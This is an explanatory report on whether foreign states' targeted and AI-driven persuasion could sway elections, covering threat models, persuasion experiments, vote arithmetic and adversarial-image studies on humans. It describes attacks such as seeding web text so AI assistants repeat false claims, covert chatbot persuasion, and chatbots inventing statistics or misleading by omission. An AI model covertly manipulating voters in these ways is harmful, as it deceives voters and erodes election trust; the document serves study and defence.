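# Attacks on voters' judgement: could targeted persuasion by foreign states undermine elections, and what would protect against it?

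## What counts as an attack on voters' judgement, and how its effect is measured

Governments have long tried to sway the public in rival countries. *How Foreign Governments Sway Voters with Online Manipulation*, an opinion article in Scientific American, recounts two examples. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the lie that the United States had manufactured AIDS, and before the 2016 US presidential election Russian operators posed as Americans on Facebook. Such a campaign is called an influence operation, which is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country, usually while hiding its origin. Elections are an obvious target because a small change of opinion on one day can change a government for years. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or conversation on request, has recently made these operations cheaper by letting a small team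 write for many audiences in many languages.

Whether targeted persuasion by foreign states could decide an election is a question of fact, but people who argue about it often mean different things by "manipulation". The word can refer to a lie, a hidden sponsor, an appeal to fear, or simply an effective advert for an opponent. Many of the figures in circulation also sound like numbers of votes but measure something else.

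### Telling an attack from a campaign

A cognitive attack is a deliberate attempt to shift people's judgement or choice by exploiting how they perceive, learn or reason, to the attacker's advantage. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) use a similar definition in *Cognitive Warfare*, written for US military readers, in which the attacker may use deceptive information but does not have to.

But election campaigns routinely do much of this. Consultants pick ominous music, repeat a slogan until it feels true, and quote the opponent's worst sentence. Four tests help distinguish an attack from ordinary campaigning: whether the sender hides who they are, whether the message is deceptive, whether it works by exploiting a weakness, and what the sender wants.

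Influence can be covert in two ways. The sponsor can hide behind a false name while the advert is plainly an advert, or the influence itself can be hidden, so that people do not notice what is affecting their decisions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, focus on hidden influence. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion takes away the other options. Deception is only one form of manipulation, since a manipulator can also play on desire, guilt, or mental shortcuts such as following the crowd. Some philosophers reply that an open guilt trip is manipulative too. The dispute matters less for elections, because foreign operations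 usually hide at least the sponsor.

Exploitation is the hardest test to apply. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. It separates harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves that person worse off. The distinction matters because, across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Computer science has a stricter concept of exploiting a weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a system misjudges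 it. Whether human minds have flaws of that sort is a separate question.

A political party wants votes, and voters discount its claims because they know this. A foreign state may want a friendlier government, or it may only want citizens to quarrel and distrust the vote count, in which case it hardly cares who wins.

No single test determines whether a campaign is an attack on voters' judgement. The definition depends on whether the campaign exploits people and what it aims to do. It doesn't require a hidden origin or deception, but these are the usual ways of exploiting people, and investigators can prove them with payment records and forged documents. There is no comparable evidence to collect when a campaign exploits a cognitive bias.

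### Three awkward cases

Suppose a foreign intelligence service invents a community group and, in its name, buys adverts that accurately report real police shootings to Black voters. Something close to this happened in 2016. According to Scientific American, most of the Facebook adverts that Russia bought targeted African Americans, with messages about race, justice and police that were not necessarily false. In the invented example, the content is true but the named source is false. People use a speaker's identity to decide how much weight to give the words, and a reader who thinks a neighbour is talking will give more trust than they would give a foreign spy agency. The operation exploits that trust, so it is a cognitive attack even though the text contains no false claim. If the service published the same facts under its own name, that would be ordinary propaganda. *Online Influence Campaigns*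 (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that inauthentic behaviour need not involve falsehood.

Suppose a woman reads a false rumour that the polling stations in her county will close early, believes it, and forwards it to forty friends. Her message might keep more people from voting than many foreign adverts do, but she is not attacking anyone, because she is not trying to deceive. Researchers call this misinformation. If a local party worker invented the story, that worker carried out a domestic cognitive attack. If a foreign operator invented it, she is unwittingly spreading it for an influence operation. The *FMI Primer* (2024), from the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes how foreign actors rely on Americans, some knowing and some not, to lend a story credibility. Her friends receive the same text in every case, so they can't classify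 it without knowing where it started, which voters almost never know.

The third case is the hardest. A chatbot talks with a voter for six minutes, supports one candidate throughout, and says nothing untrue. David Rand, a senior author on large experiments with chatbots and voters, told Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Every advocate omits things, though, and a bot that openly works for a campaign is about as objectionable as a leaflet. The bot is more objectionable when the voter believes it is a neutral assistant and does not know that somebody told it which side to take, because the voter is then less guarded than they would be with a canvasser. Disclosing the sponsor matters more than disclosing that the speaker is a machine. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to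 Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly varied whether a chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI, and the label made no detectable difference to how far it moved people on immigration policy.

### Overlapping terms, and what lies outside them

Targeted persuasion is content, true or false, that someone has chosen or written for particular people or groups in order to change what they think or do. Microtargeting is one form of it, in which data about individuals is used to choose who sees which message. Disinformation is content that its source knows to be false or misleading. AI-generated persuasion is any persuasive message or conversation that an AI model writes. A health ministry's letter to pensioners about flu jabs is targeted persuasion, but not disinformation or AI-generated persuasion. A forged video sent to everybody is disinformation without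 targeting. A chatbot that invents statistics to suit the voter it is talking to is all three. Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, an experiment showing that conversations with AI change minds does not alone show whether tailoring helped.

Hacking a voting system differs from persuasion because an intruder who alters the register, the machines or the tally changes the count whatever voters want. Persuasion changes how people vote, and the count records those votes accurately. Officials can catch a false tally by checking it against paper ballots, but a recount can't detect persuasion because the ballots are genuine. Hacking can also serve persuasion, as when someone steals a politician's emails by phishing and publishes them to embarrass a campaign. Any effect on the election then comes from changing people's opinions.

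Official terminology is inconsistent. "Election interference" broadly means any covert foreign attempt to affect an election, but US intelligence agencies use it only for efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold one. They call attempts to shape the outcome or the public mood "election influence". So when the Foreign Malign Influence Center repeats the assessment that no foreign government attempted interference in 2020 or 2022, it is not ruling out covert persuasion. The European Union uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", which its diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), defines as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. The fact that most of this behaviour is legal helps explain why governments find it hard to police.

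### Five threat models

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what limits them. Rushing and colleagues similarly ask for the attacker's objectives, capabilities and the cost of keeping the effort going. Talk of "AI swinging elections" usually leaves out the limits, which differ greatly between the five models below.

| Threat | Attacker | Aim | Means | Limits |
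|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass covert advertising | State agency or hired firm with money and false identities | Shift opinion slightly among very many people, or deepen divisions | Paid and unpaid posts under invented names | Small effect per viewer; louder domestic campaigns; account removals |
| Narrow targeting | Agency with data on individual voters | Win over the undecided, or keep the reluctant at home | Microtargeting | Unreliable data; few people to reach, so each must move a lot |
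| AI conversation at scale | State with access to a capable model | Change minds one at a time | Chatbots and messaging accounts | People must agree to talk, and keep talking |
| Fabricated scandal before the vote | State able to forge a recording or document | Damage a candidate before a correction spreads | A forgery that genuine local voices pick up | Journalists' checks; voters who have already decided; little chance of a second try |
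| Planting material for AI assistants | Operator of many websites | Have assistants repeat false claims as neutral fact | Large volumes of text that models may learn from or look up | Developers' filters; no control over who asks what, or when |

Mass advertising produces the largest but least informative figures. Russian material reportedly reached 126 million Americans on Facebook around the 2016 election. Reach and clicks show that a message reached people, but Rushing and colleagues object to treating them as evidence that anyone's judgement changed.

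Narrow targeting includes demobilisation, which means persuading people not to vote rather than to vote differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while actions changed mainly among people who did. If elections work similarly, an attacker would need to target different people to change turnout than to change vote choice. However, the experiment did not test demobilisation, because participants were only encouraged to act, never discouraged from acting.

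AI is already highly persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 paper covering four experiments and 18,978 conversations, found that AI was more persuasive than selected human experts who had large incentives to win. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters by text, so a channel for AI persuasion exists, but voters willing to reply are scarce.

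A fabricated scandal has to hold up only until the polls close. The EEAS recorded AI tools in 27% of the manipulation incidents it detected in 2025, and it reports that cloned voices are now standard in fake videos. It also found that much of the material was poor and drew little engagement. One defence is prebunking, also called inoculation, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Defenders can warn only about the technique if nobody has seen the forgery yet.

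Planting material for AI assistants is the least understood of the five. The EEAS says that one Russian network, Portal Kombat, is suspected of flooding the web with low-quality text in many languages to influence what models learn. A suspected attempt is not evidence of an effect on voters. The method also looks slow and hard to time for a polling day, so it seems better suited to wearing down trust over years than to changing the result of a particular election.

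### From messages to measured effects

Asking people whether a message seems persuasive is a poor way to tell whether such an attack has worked. Chen and colleagues point out that these ratings rarely track real changes of mind, and they criticise OpenAI for relying on them when it assessed its o1 model. Comparing people who saw an advert with people who did not is little better, because advertisers choose their audience, so the two groups already differed before the advert ran.

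Random assignment solves that problem. Researchers let chance decide who gets the message, so on average the two groups differ in nothing else. The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people given the message and people not given it (the control group). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the difference in average opinion after the conversation. Effects are usually given in percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between percentages or between scores on a 0 to 100 scale. If 43% of people given the message back a policy and 40% of the control group do, the effect is 3pp.

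The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group does instead. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs an AI conversation on a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of simply chatting with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs slanted information cards, so a result of zero in that design would mean that the chatbot had no more effect than the cards, even if both changed people's views.

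Then there is the gap between the people an attacker targets and the people who actually take in the message. Chen and colleagues measured it by running adverts on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a chat with their bot. Of 8,253 users who saw the advert, 73 typed at least two statements to it, or 0.9%. In the team's survey experiment, where everyone had to take part, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13pp. If the volunteers on Meta responded just as strongly, and people who ignored the advert did not change at all, the effect on everyone targeted is

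0.009 × 13pp ≈ 0.12pp.

Both figures are correct. The larger one measures how persuasive the conversation is, and the smaller one measures the effect an attacker would get by showing the advert to a whole electorate. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because people are more attentive in paid surveys. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advert's effect in a survey would remain outside it. The median answer was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

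Effects also fade. The 13pp gain had shrunk to about 5pp when participants answered again some five weeks later. On an index that averaged three related questions, the effect of the same conversations fell proportionally less, from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so the share that lasts depends partly on the measure. It may also depend on who came back, since only 3,412 of the 5,198 people who took the first survey took the second. Rand told the news agency AFP, in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that in the chatbot experiments he helped to lead, about half the effect survived a month in Britain, where the conversations were about political issues, and a third in the United States, where they were about the presidential candidates. This fading matters to an attacker who starts months before the vote, but not to one who starts two days before it.

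The measured effect can also depend on whether a study tracks opinions or behaviour. Across 15 versions of the AI conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much a version changed opinions of a petition and how many people it got to sign (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ranking persuasive techniques by their effect on opinion may therefore be useless for predicting which ones most affect behaviour.

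The most common misreading is to treat the average shift on a preference scale as the share of voters who switched. Imagine a scale on which 0 means certain support for candidate A, 100 means certain support for candidate B, and the vote flips at 50. If five voters stand at 30 and five at 80, a message that moves each of them 3 points towards B shifts the average by 3 points but changes no votes. A message that moves one A supporter from 30 to 60 and leaves the other nine alone also shifts the average by 3 points, but it switches one voter in ten. If the five A supporters had started at 48, moving everyone 3 points would have switched all five, half the electorate. A 3-point push would switch exactly 3% of people if voters were spread evenly along the scale, but committed partisans tend to bunch towards the ends.

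The two measures are easy to confuse because they have given similar numbers in real results. Before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Waldron reports, and about one US participant in 25 switched their stated choice, according to Rand. In Canada and Poland, the figures were roughly 10 points and one in ten. The numbers may not match in another electorate. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, offers a less dramatic interpretation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which is that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own. The one in 25 who switched had changed only a survey answer, and Rand cautioned that stating an intention is not the same as voting.

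## Three views of the danger and the points on which they differ

Researchers can agree on how to measure persuasion and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Some think that human minds, like software, have weaknesses that can be exploited, and that a capable enough AI will find them. Others think that voters are too hard to reach, and too settled in their opinions, for AI to decide elections. A third group thinks that a foreign state can damage an election without changing anyone's vote, so vote totals are the wrong thing to watch.

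The people who fear exploits and the people who doubt them disagree mostly about how many votes an attacker could switch. Simple arithmetic shows which parts of that disagreement matter. The worry about trust can't be reduced to a number of votes.

### Minds with exploits

In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein began with a known weakness of artificial neural networks. Tiny, calculated changes to a photograph of a bear can make an image classifier label it a truck, or anything else. His second premise was that the human brain shares some of this weakness. His team showed people two images, neither of a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. Hard-to-see changes designed to fool machines biased people's answers by 2 to 3%.

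He then asked what a much more capable system could do. Twitter's feed only rearranges existing posts, yet it can keep him scrolling for two hours. If an AI generated video, audio and text live, tailored to his brain using his online history, "I wouldn't stand a chance", he said.

The step from images to elections is weak. Sohl-Dickstein offered the experiment as a motivating example, and the effects he feared were addiction, outrage and buying a certain brand of soda, not voting. Researchers can run a vision model as often as they like and see exactly how each change affects its output. Nobody has a comparable model of how a particular voter decides, and the secret ballot hides the result an attacker most needs to see. An attacker can use clicks, replies and survey answers instead, but these can mislead. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the AI that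 changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

Still, a search can succeed without any theory of the mind's flaws, and some of the best evidence for this comes from two leading sceptics, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017). Their *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* describes how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded to its visits, then concentrated on those voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Working America needed canvassers and follow-up surveys to run its experiments. An AI system could try far more messages on far more people, but it would still have to find out afterwards what they thought.

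Burtell and Woodside (2023) raise a similar fear in *Artificial Influence*, but without assuming any flaw in perception. They argue that persuasion works best when it is personal, and that until now personal persuasion has needed a human for each conversation. With AI, a single operator could persuade millions of people directly, rather than persuading a few who then persuade others, so opinion might shift faster than political institutions could react. They also expect people to form attachments to chatbots. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, and its sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Such a companion could ask its user about last night's debate and then subtly cast doubt on one of the candidates.

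Their evidence that personal messages work best is thin, because it comes from a survey in which customers said they liked personalised recommendations. They argue more convincingly that banning companies from using persuasive AI may leave it to foreign states and criminals, who can ignore the ban.

King's College London's *Weaponising AI* argues that AI persuades by producing huge numbers of factual-sounding claims, which don't have to be accurate, rather than through psychology or personalisation. Voters are then vulnerable simply because they reasonably give weight to evidence but can't check twenty claims in the middle of a conversation. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) fits this view, since chatbots in the experiments with voters used politeness and evidence more than other tactics. If King's College London is right, keeping personal data away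 from attackers would do little to protect voters.

### Voters who are hard to reach and harder to move

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called AI deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb", as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) think warnings like this leave out most of the steps between making a message and changing a vote. People have to see the message, believe it, and care about it enough to vote differently.

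AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give voters more time to look at them. Simon and Altay point out that most people get their news from a few familiar sources, and that false political content mainly reaches a small group who go looking for it and already have plenty to choose from. The argument is weaker where little information is available, and they accept that AI content could have more influence there. A contest for a county office may therefore be easier to disturb than a presidential race.

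Sceptics can point to the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the adverts, and Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title, but the losses don't prove that the adverts did nothing, because the party might have lost by more without them. The spending is better evidence for the sceptics, since it shows that campaigns still have to pay a great deal to get cheaply made content seen.

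The next obstacle is getting people to believe the message. Simon and Altay draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people check what they hear against what they already know, weigh the reasons for it, and consider who is speaking. Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at spotting false news, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. Repeating a claim makes it more believable in laboratory studies, but when researchers repeated Donald Trump's false statements to people, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less.

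This argument is less reassuring about covert foreign operations than about open ones, because voters can only judge a message by its source if they know what the source is. Simon and Altay's claim that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy is true of an unknown account, but an operator can impersonate someone voters already trust, for example by cloning their voice.

Voters may believe a message without changing their vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They explain that by election day voters have already heard the main arguments and kept the ones they care about, and that they decide most of what remains by party label. Few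 Americans still hold views that draw them towards the other party. The experiments did find effects in votes without a party label, such as primaries and referendums.

The other side's messages cancelling out the campaign's can't explain the zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found. As they point out, chance decided which individuals or areas received the campaign's contact, so an opponent who didn't know the assignment could not have answered only the people in the treatment group.

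None of those experiments tested a conversation with an AI, and newer evidence on such conversations weakens the sceptical case. In mid-2025 Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. AIhub has since reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters roughly four times as far as adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. AI has also beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations.

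The sceptics now have a stronger case about reach. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But that figure counts only people who went to a chatbot themselves, and chatbots can also contact voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

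### Harm without switched votes

After the midterms, experts suggested that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). The reasoning is that elections have to choose a winner and also convince the losing side that it lost. A foreign state that only wants a weaker rival can attack the losers' acceptance of the result without trying to change how people vote.

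Discrediting a result is easier than changing votes in several ways. The attacker doesn't need to know which districts will be close, and can continue after the polls close. Nor does the attacker have to overcome people's loyalties. Kalla and Broockman's evidence is about how hard it is to get voters to abandon their party, but a rumour of a rigged count gives the loser's supporters a reason to stand by their candidate, so party loyalty could make the result easier to discredit.

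Election officials share the concern. Bode and Groome report that officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset, and that one of their main worries is that AI-generated content will undermine it. Their worries are informed, but they don't show how much damage, if any, such content has done.

An attacker may not need to forge anything. In 2024 a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes, because the side of her plane showed no reflection of the people. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and the plane was angled away from it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The public had by then heard months of warnings about AI deception. If such warnings encourage people to doubt real pictures, they also do some harm.

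Simon and Altay also doubt this. They note that politicians denied inconvenient evidence long before AI, and that nobody has shown that AI makes the denials much more successful. Trust depends on many other things, including partisanship, and people who are unsure what is real may rely more on news sources they already know. But they cite one small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

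It is also hard to say how much of any fall in trust a foreign operation caused. The accusation about Harris's crowd came out of the domestic campaign, and researchers can't randomly assign some countries to receive foreign rumours and others not. Someone could still reasonably think that foreign operations do serious harm even if they switch almost no votes.

### How many votes an attacker could switch

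The dispute about votes comes down to a multiplication:

votes switched = electorate × share reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last − switches that rival campaigning undoes

"Reached" means that someone took the message in, not just that it appeared on their screen. Each voter who switches candidates moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Persuading a candidate's supporter to stay at home moves the margin by one.

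Take three inputs purely as illustrations. The attacker reaches 1% of voters, 3% of those reached switch, and a third of the switches last until election day. The last two are close to what Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found in the United States, where about one participant in 25 changed their stated choice and a third of the effect on attitudes survived a month. Suppose also that rival campaigning undoes nothing. With 14 million voters, the result is

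14,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 1,400 switched votes,

which moves the margin by 2,800. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three states that decided the 2016 presidential election, had about 14 million voters between them and a combined margin of about 80,000. Florida, which decided the 2000 election, had about 6 million voters and a margin of 537. Keeping the same rates of switching and lasting, one person in every hundred reached ends up voting differently, so the attacker would need to reach the following numbers.

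| | Three deciding states, 2016 | Florida, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 14 million | 6 million |
| Margin | about 80,000 | 537 |
| Lasting switches needed | about 40,000 | 269 |
| People to reach | about 4 million | about 27,000 |
| Share of voters to reach | about 29% | under 0.5% |

The 2016 figure is too low for a real attacker. Hillary Clinton needed all three states, so the switched votes would have had to be divided among them in proportion to their margins, and any extra in Wisconsin would not have helped her.

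Swinging Florida looks easy only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand that the presidency would depend on 537 votes there. An attacker planning in the summer would have to work in every state that might turn out to be close, and most of that effort would make no difference. When a margin is that small, almost anything could have decided the election, including the weather. A foreign operation could also decide an election that close, but this wouldn't give its sponsor dependable control over who wins.

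By the sceptics' own estimates, an effect too small for the experiments to distinguish from zero could still decide a close election, provided the attacker could contact nearly everyone. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, which they call "substantively zero". Their most optimistic figure is one in 175. These effects were measured near election day, so they would fade little before the vote. If an attacker did as well as a real campaign and contacted all 14 million voters, one in 800 would give 17,500 switches, less than half the number needed, and one in 175 would give 80,000, twice the number needed. The data are also compatible with no effect at all.

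The absence of visible effects is weak evidence against the danger. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse in 2024, polling discrepancies would probably have revealed it. That counts against a large shift, but if 40,000 of 14 million voters switched, the change would be 0.3%, which ordinary polling error would hide. Simon and Altay accept that they can't exclude subtler effects.

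A rival campaign can't rebut a private conversation it doesn't know about, so a covert operation may keep more of its gains than an open one. But if the operation is exposed, voters may punish the candidate it was helping, who could then lose more votes than the operation won.

The same calculation applies to persuading people not to vote. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. If 3% had obeyed (an invented figure), 600 people would have stayed at home, and the margin would have changed by at most 600 votes.

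### Could an AI talk to every American voter for $1 million?

*The era of AI persuasion in elections is about to begin*, a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, estimates that an AI could converse with every registered voter in the United States for less than $1 million. There are roughly 174 million registered voters, so the cost would be less than 0.6 cents each.

This is a plausible price for text alone. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation for the computing in their experiments, or $8.7 million for 174 million registered voters, and a smaller or newer model could cost much less. But the estimate leaves out the cost of getting people to talk. When Chen and colleagues included recruitment, a conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how they found people, and computing made up about 2% of the lower figure. At those prices, talking to every registered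 voter would cost between $416 million and $640 million.

Even that assumes every voter can be reached at some price, which isn't true. The cheapest method used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. The other method was advertising on Meta's platforms, where fewer than one viewer in a hundred entered a real exchange, even when offered a dollar. Chen and colleagues think that response may have been unusually good because a university was running the advert.

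At these rates, the 4 million conversations needed in the three states in 2016 would cost about $10 million to $15 million, which a foreign government could easily afford. But if all 14 million voters there saw the paid advert once, only about 124,000 would talk to the bot, or 3% of the number needed. In Florida in 2000, the same advert would have produced about 53,000 conversations, roughly twice as many as needed. A large operation would run out of people willing to talk long before it ran out of money. Higher payments or repeated adverts would attract more people, but would also make the operation easier to notice.

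An attacker who wanted the most persuasion per dollar might do better to buy ordinary video adverts than to use chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and adverts $100, though they measured changes in support for an immigration policy rather than votes. Their comparison also depends heavily on the cautious assumption that adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest figure any of their experts gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

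### The disputed points

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of switched votes. But some can grow more than others. The table uses the same illustrative inputs as before to show how much each disputed point could change the result.

| Disputed point | Where it enters the sum | Illustrative value | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Share who switch, perhaps also reach | None assumed | Unknown |
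| Effect size | Share who switch | 3% | About 3 times, if one in ten switch as in Canada and Poland |
| Gain from tailoring | Share who switch | Not separated from effect size | Depends on how much it adds to a good general message |
| Reach | Share reached | 1% | Up to 100 times |
| Persistence | Share of switches that last | One third | At most 3 times |
| Harm without changed votes | Nowhere | None | Not measurable in votes |

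Reach has by far the most room to grow, so an error in estimating it would matter more than an error in estimating how persuasive a conversation is. If AI companions or text messages drew a quarter of voters into conversation, 25 times as many would switch their vote, even if the AI became no more persuasive. But the share who switch could fall as the audience grows, because the people who are easiest to draw into conversation may be unusual. Chen and colleagues noticed that participants recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta.

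Exploitability matters because it could let attackers persuade people without a conversation. Sohl-Dickstein's altered images affected people who only looked at them. If something similar could change a political preference, an attacker could reach everyone who scrolls past a picture and would no longer be limited by how few people are willing to talk. His experiment doesn't show that this is possible, but discovering that it is would do more than any other finding to overturn the sceptics' case.

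The sceptics and the people who fear exploits also disagree about tailoring messages to individuals. Simon and Altay doubt that attackers can get accurate, current personal data, and they cite experiments in which GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its general ones. Burtell and Woodside expect a chatbot to learn what it needs from the user over months of conversation, an effect that a test of single messages would not measure.

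Persuasion doesn't have to last as long if an attacker acts late, but Kalla and Broockman found that the kinds of contact that worked months before an election usually stopped working close to it. An attacker would have to choose between acting early, with effects that fade before the vote, and acting late, when voters have already made up their minds, unless AI conversation works late in a campaign where canvassing and adverts don't.

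To judge whether foreign operations damage trust, researchers need to know whether voters whose side loses an election still accept the result, and how much of any change in that acceptance a foreign state caused. Estimates of how many votes were switched cannot show either of these.

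## Whether human minds can be fooled the way neural networks are

Sohl-Dickstein's worry about exploits in human minds grew out of work on altered photographs, and he helped run the two main experiments that tested such photographs on people. Those experiments measured what people see, which is only distantly related to how they vote. Other researchers have attacked how people learn from rewards and how they take advice from an AI, and some of the effects they found were much larger.

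### Altered pictures

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. It returns a probability for every category it knows, such as 95% for "bear" and almost nothing for "truck". Someone with access to the network can calculate how a slight change in each number would affect the probability of "truck". They nudge every number in the direction that helps, calculate again, and repeat, without letting any number stray more than a small distance ε from where it started. In symbols, they look for the altered picture X′ that minimises

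−log P(truck | X′), where no number in X′ differs from the original by more than ε.

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so changes too small to notice one by one can together change a neural network's answer. Changing each number by at most 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, can be enough, as Elsayed and Mozer explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024).

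Nobody can do this calculation on a brain. But pictures that fool one network often fool others the attacker has never seen, and they do so more reliably if they were designed to fool several networks at once. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such pictures would also fool people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed pictures to fool ten networks at once, blurring each network's input to imitate the human eye. They then showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each and asked them to press a button for one of two categories, such as cat or dog.

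As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them to the picture, which kept the amount of distortion but spoiled the design. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 made more mistakes with the normal alteration than with the upside-down one. In another version, neither answer was right. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the category the alteration pointed to more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

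These alterations were fairly large (ε was 32 or more), and they generally didn't change what people saw when they could look for as long as they liked. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations, with ε between 2 and 16. In three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people saw two altered copies of one picture side by side. In one experiment, for example, they saw two copies of a picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer copy.

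At the smallest alteration, people in that experiment chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to design the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human result would arise if the alteration decided one answer in 25 and people guessed the rest. The difference of 2 percentage points from chance is at the low end of the 2 to 3% that Sohl-Dickstein quoted. Larger alterations had larger effects, and the average bias across all four sizes was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the experiment.

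The effect is small but real, and people were mostly unaware of it. Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. But the researchers could detect the effect only because they had removed everything else that might guide the choice. Neither omelette looks like a cat, whereas most voters looking at a ballot paper have plenty to guide them.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues thought their method might make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but left open whether something similar could change how trustworthy the politician looks.

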